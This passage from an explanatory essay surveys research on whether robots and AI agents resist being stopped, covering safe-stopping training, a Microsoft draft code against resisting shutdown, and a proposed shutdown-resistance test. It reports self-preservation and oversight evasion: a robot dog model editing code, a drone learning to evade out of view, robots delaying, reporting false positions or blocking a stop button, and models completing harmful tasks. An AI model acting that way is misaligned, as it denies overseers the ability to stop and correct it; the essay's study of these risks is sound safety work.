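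The researchers want independent safety certification like that used in aviation and medicine, and they say a language model should not be the only system controlling a robot. They first released the paper in June 2024, so newer models may well do better. But no model declined a harmful task with a robot arm in Sun and Zhang's 2026 tests, so there is little reason to assume this.

### Stopping halfway through

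An overseer usually wants to stop a robot that is already moving, but much safety training and testing starts from the beginning of a task. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) tests models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movement. Researchers had modified these models so that they no longer completed a prohibited task when starting from the beginning. When the modified models took over partway through the task, several finished it.

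One explanation is that if a robot never starts the task in training, it never reaches the later stages, so nobody finds out what it does there. The paper's remedy, SAFI, trains a fallback for every stage of the movement. If putting down a bottle becomes prohibited while the robot is holding it, the robot keeps holding it. Holding on is a suitable fallback for a bottle, but not when the gripper has closed on somebody's sleeve. A robot that works near people would need several fallbacks and a reliable way to choose between them.

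The problem is easier for software agents. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), an agent makes a plan, checks it if necessary, and then acts or refuses. Refusing is a separate action the agent can choose, just as it can choose to run a program, so trainers can reward it directly and auditors can see when the agent used it. Refusing also ends the task immediately, whereas a robot arm that refuses still has a weight and a position, and its motors still have to do something next.

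Both methods make a robot that receives a stop order more likely to obey it safely, but neither changes the score that might make the robot avoid the order in the first place.

### Microsoft's draft code

AI companies have also begun to include obedience to shutdown in general rules for their models. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that would require its models never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways that people can understand (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026), so there are no results yet to judge it by.

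The most useful part may be the rule that any violation of the code counts as a failure. Under this rule, the drone would lose the 10 points for a site destroyed after an evasion, instead of losing a fixed amount for each forbidden method. Flying behind the hill would then score −0.5 whenever the trainers noticed. They would have to notice at least a quarter of the time for obedience to score better on average, compared with one time in forty under a penalty of 100. The rule covers methods that nobody listed, but it needs good detection or a heavier punishment.

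A rule against resisting shutdown is also broader and harder to check than anything in the ASIMOV image test. Explicit instructions to accept shutdown sharply reduced resistance in the text experiments, so training a model on such a rule will probably help. Microsoft would still have to find out whether the model follows the rule when it controls a robot, and when the action that avoids shutdown looks like ordinary work.

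### The test that is missing

No public test appears to measure whether a trained physical system will act against its overseer. Palisade's robot dog test comes closest, but the model edited code and did nothing to the person. Li and colleagues reviewed more than 500 papers. Their summary of threats to robots lists attacks on sensors, planning and memory, along with misused tools, errors that spread through the system, and "uncontrolled self-evolution". No entry describes a robot that benefits from removing its overseer.

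The dummy experiment, in which a dummy walks either to a stop button or past it to a door, would be a reasonable start. To test a training method, researchers would need at least two versions of the same robot, one that loses points when stopped and one that is given an equal number of points to make up the loss. If only the first robot got in the dummy's way, the likely reason would be the lost points rather than clumsiness or a habit of standing in doorways.

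The test should also give the robot harmless ways to protect its score, such as a clear path round the dummy and permission to ask for more time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) criticises Anthropic's 2025 scenarios for making a harmful act the only way to preserve the model's goal, so the model may simply have been solving a puzzle. If the robot had harmless options and still chose the harmful act, its behaviour would be harder to explain that way.

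The test should include some methods of resistance that were absent from the training. For example, researchers could penalise a robot for blocking the doorway and breaking the router, then check whether it spends more time in rooms with poor reception. If it did, the penalties would have replaced one method of resistance with another, as they did with the drone and the hill. The dummy should set off at different stages of the task, including while the robot is holding something.

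Researchers scoring a robot's resistance would need to record more than collisions. Zhang and colleagues sort resistance by software agents into open objection, delay, covert action and direct intervention, and separately record how far the agent went towards preventing the outcome. The equivalents for a robot might be protesting aloud but stopping, finishing one more lap, reporting a false position, and standing in front of the stop button. Protesting aloud but stopping may be acceptable. For the other three, researchers could record how many seconds the robot delayed the stop and how hard it pushed.

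Rare behaviour would take many trials to find. If a robot never obstructed the dummy in 300 trials, its true rate of obstruction would probably be below 1%. Running that many trials is feasible, since *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* reports 612 on a real arm. The initial training would have to happen in simulation, because a robot learning by trial and error may need thousands of attempts. The simulator would have to include a person, a button and a radio signal that walls can block.

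Short trials would still miss a robot whose behavior changed slowly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that the self-preservation studies it reviewed concentrated on sudden crises and left out preventive action over long periods. Researchers could log how much of each night a patrol robot that keeps learning after deployment spends out of range of the stop signal, and compare that time over several months with the time for an identical robot that nobody interrupts.
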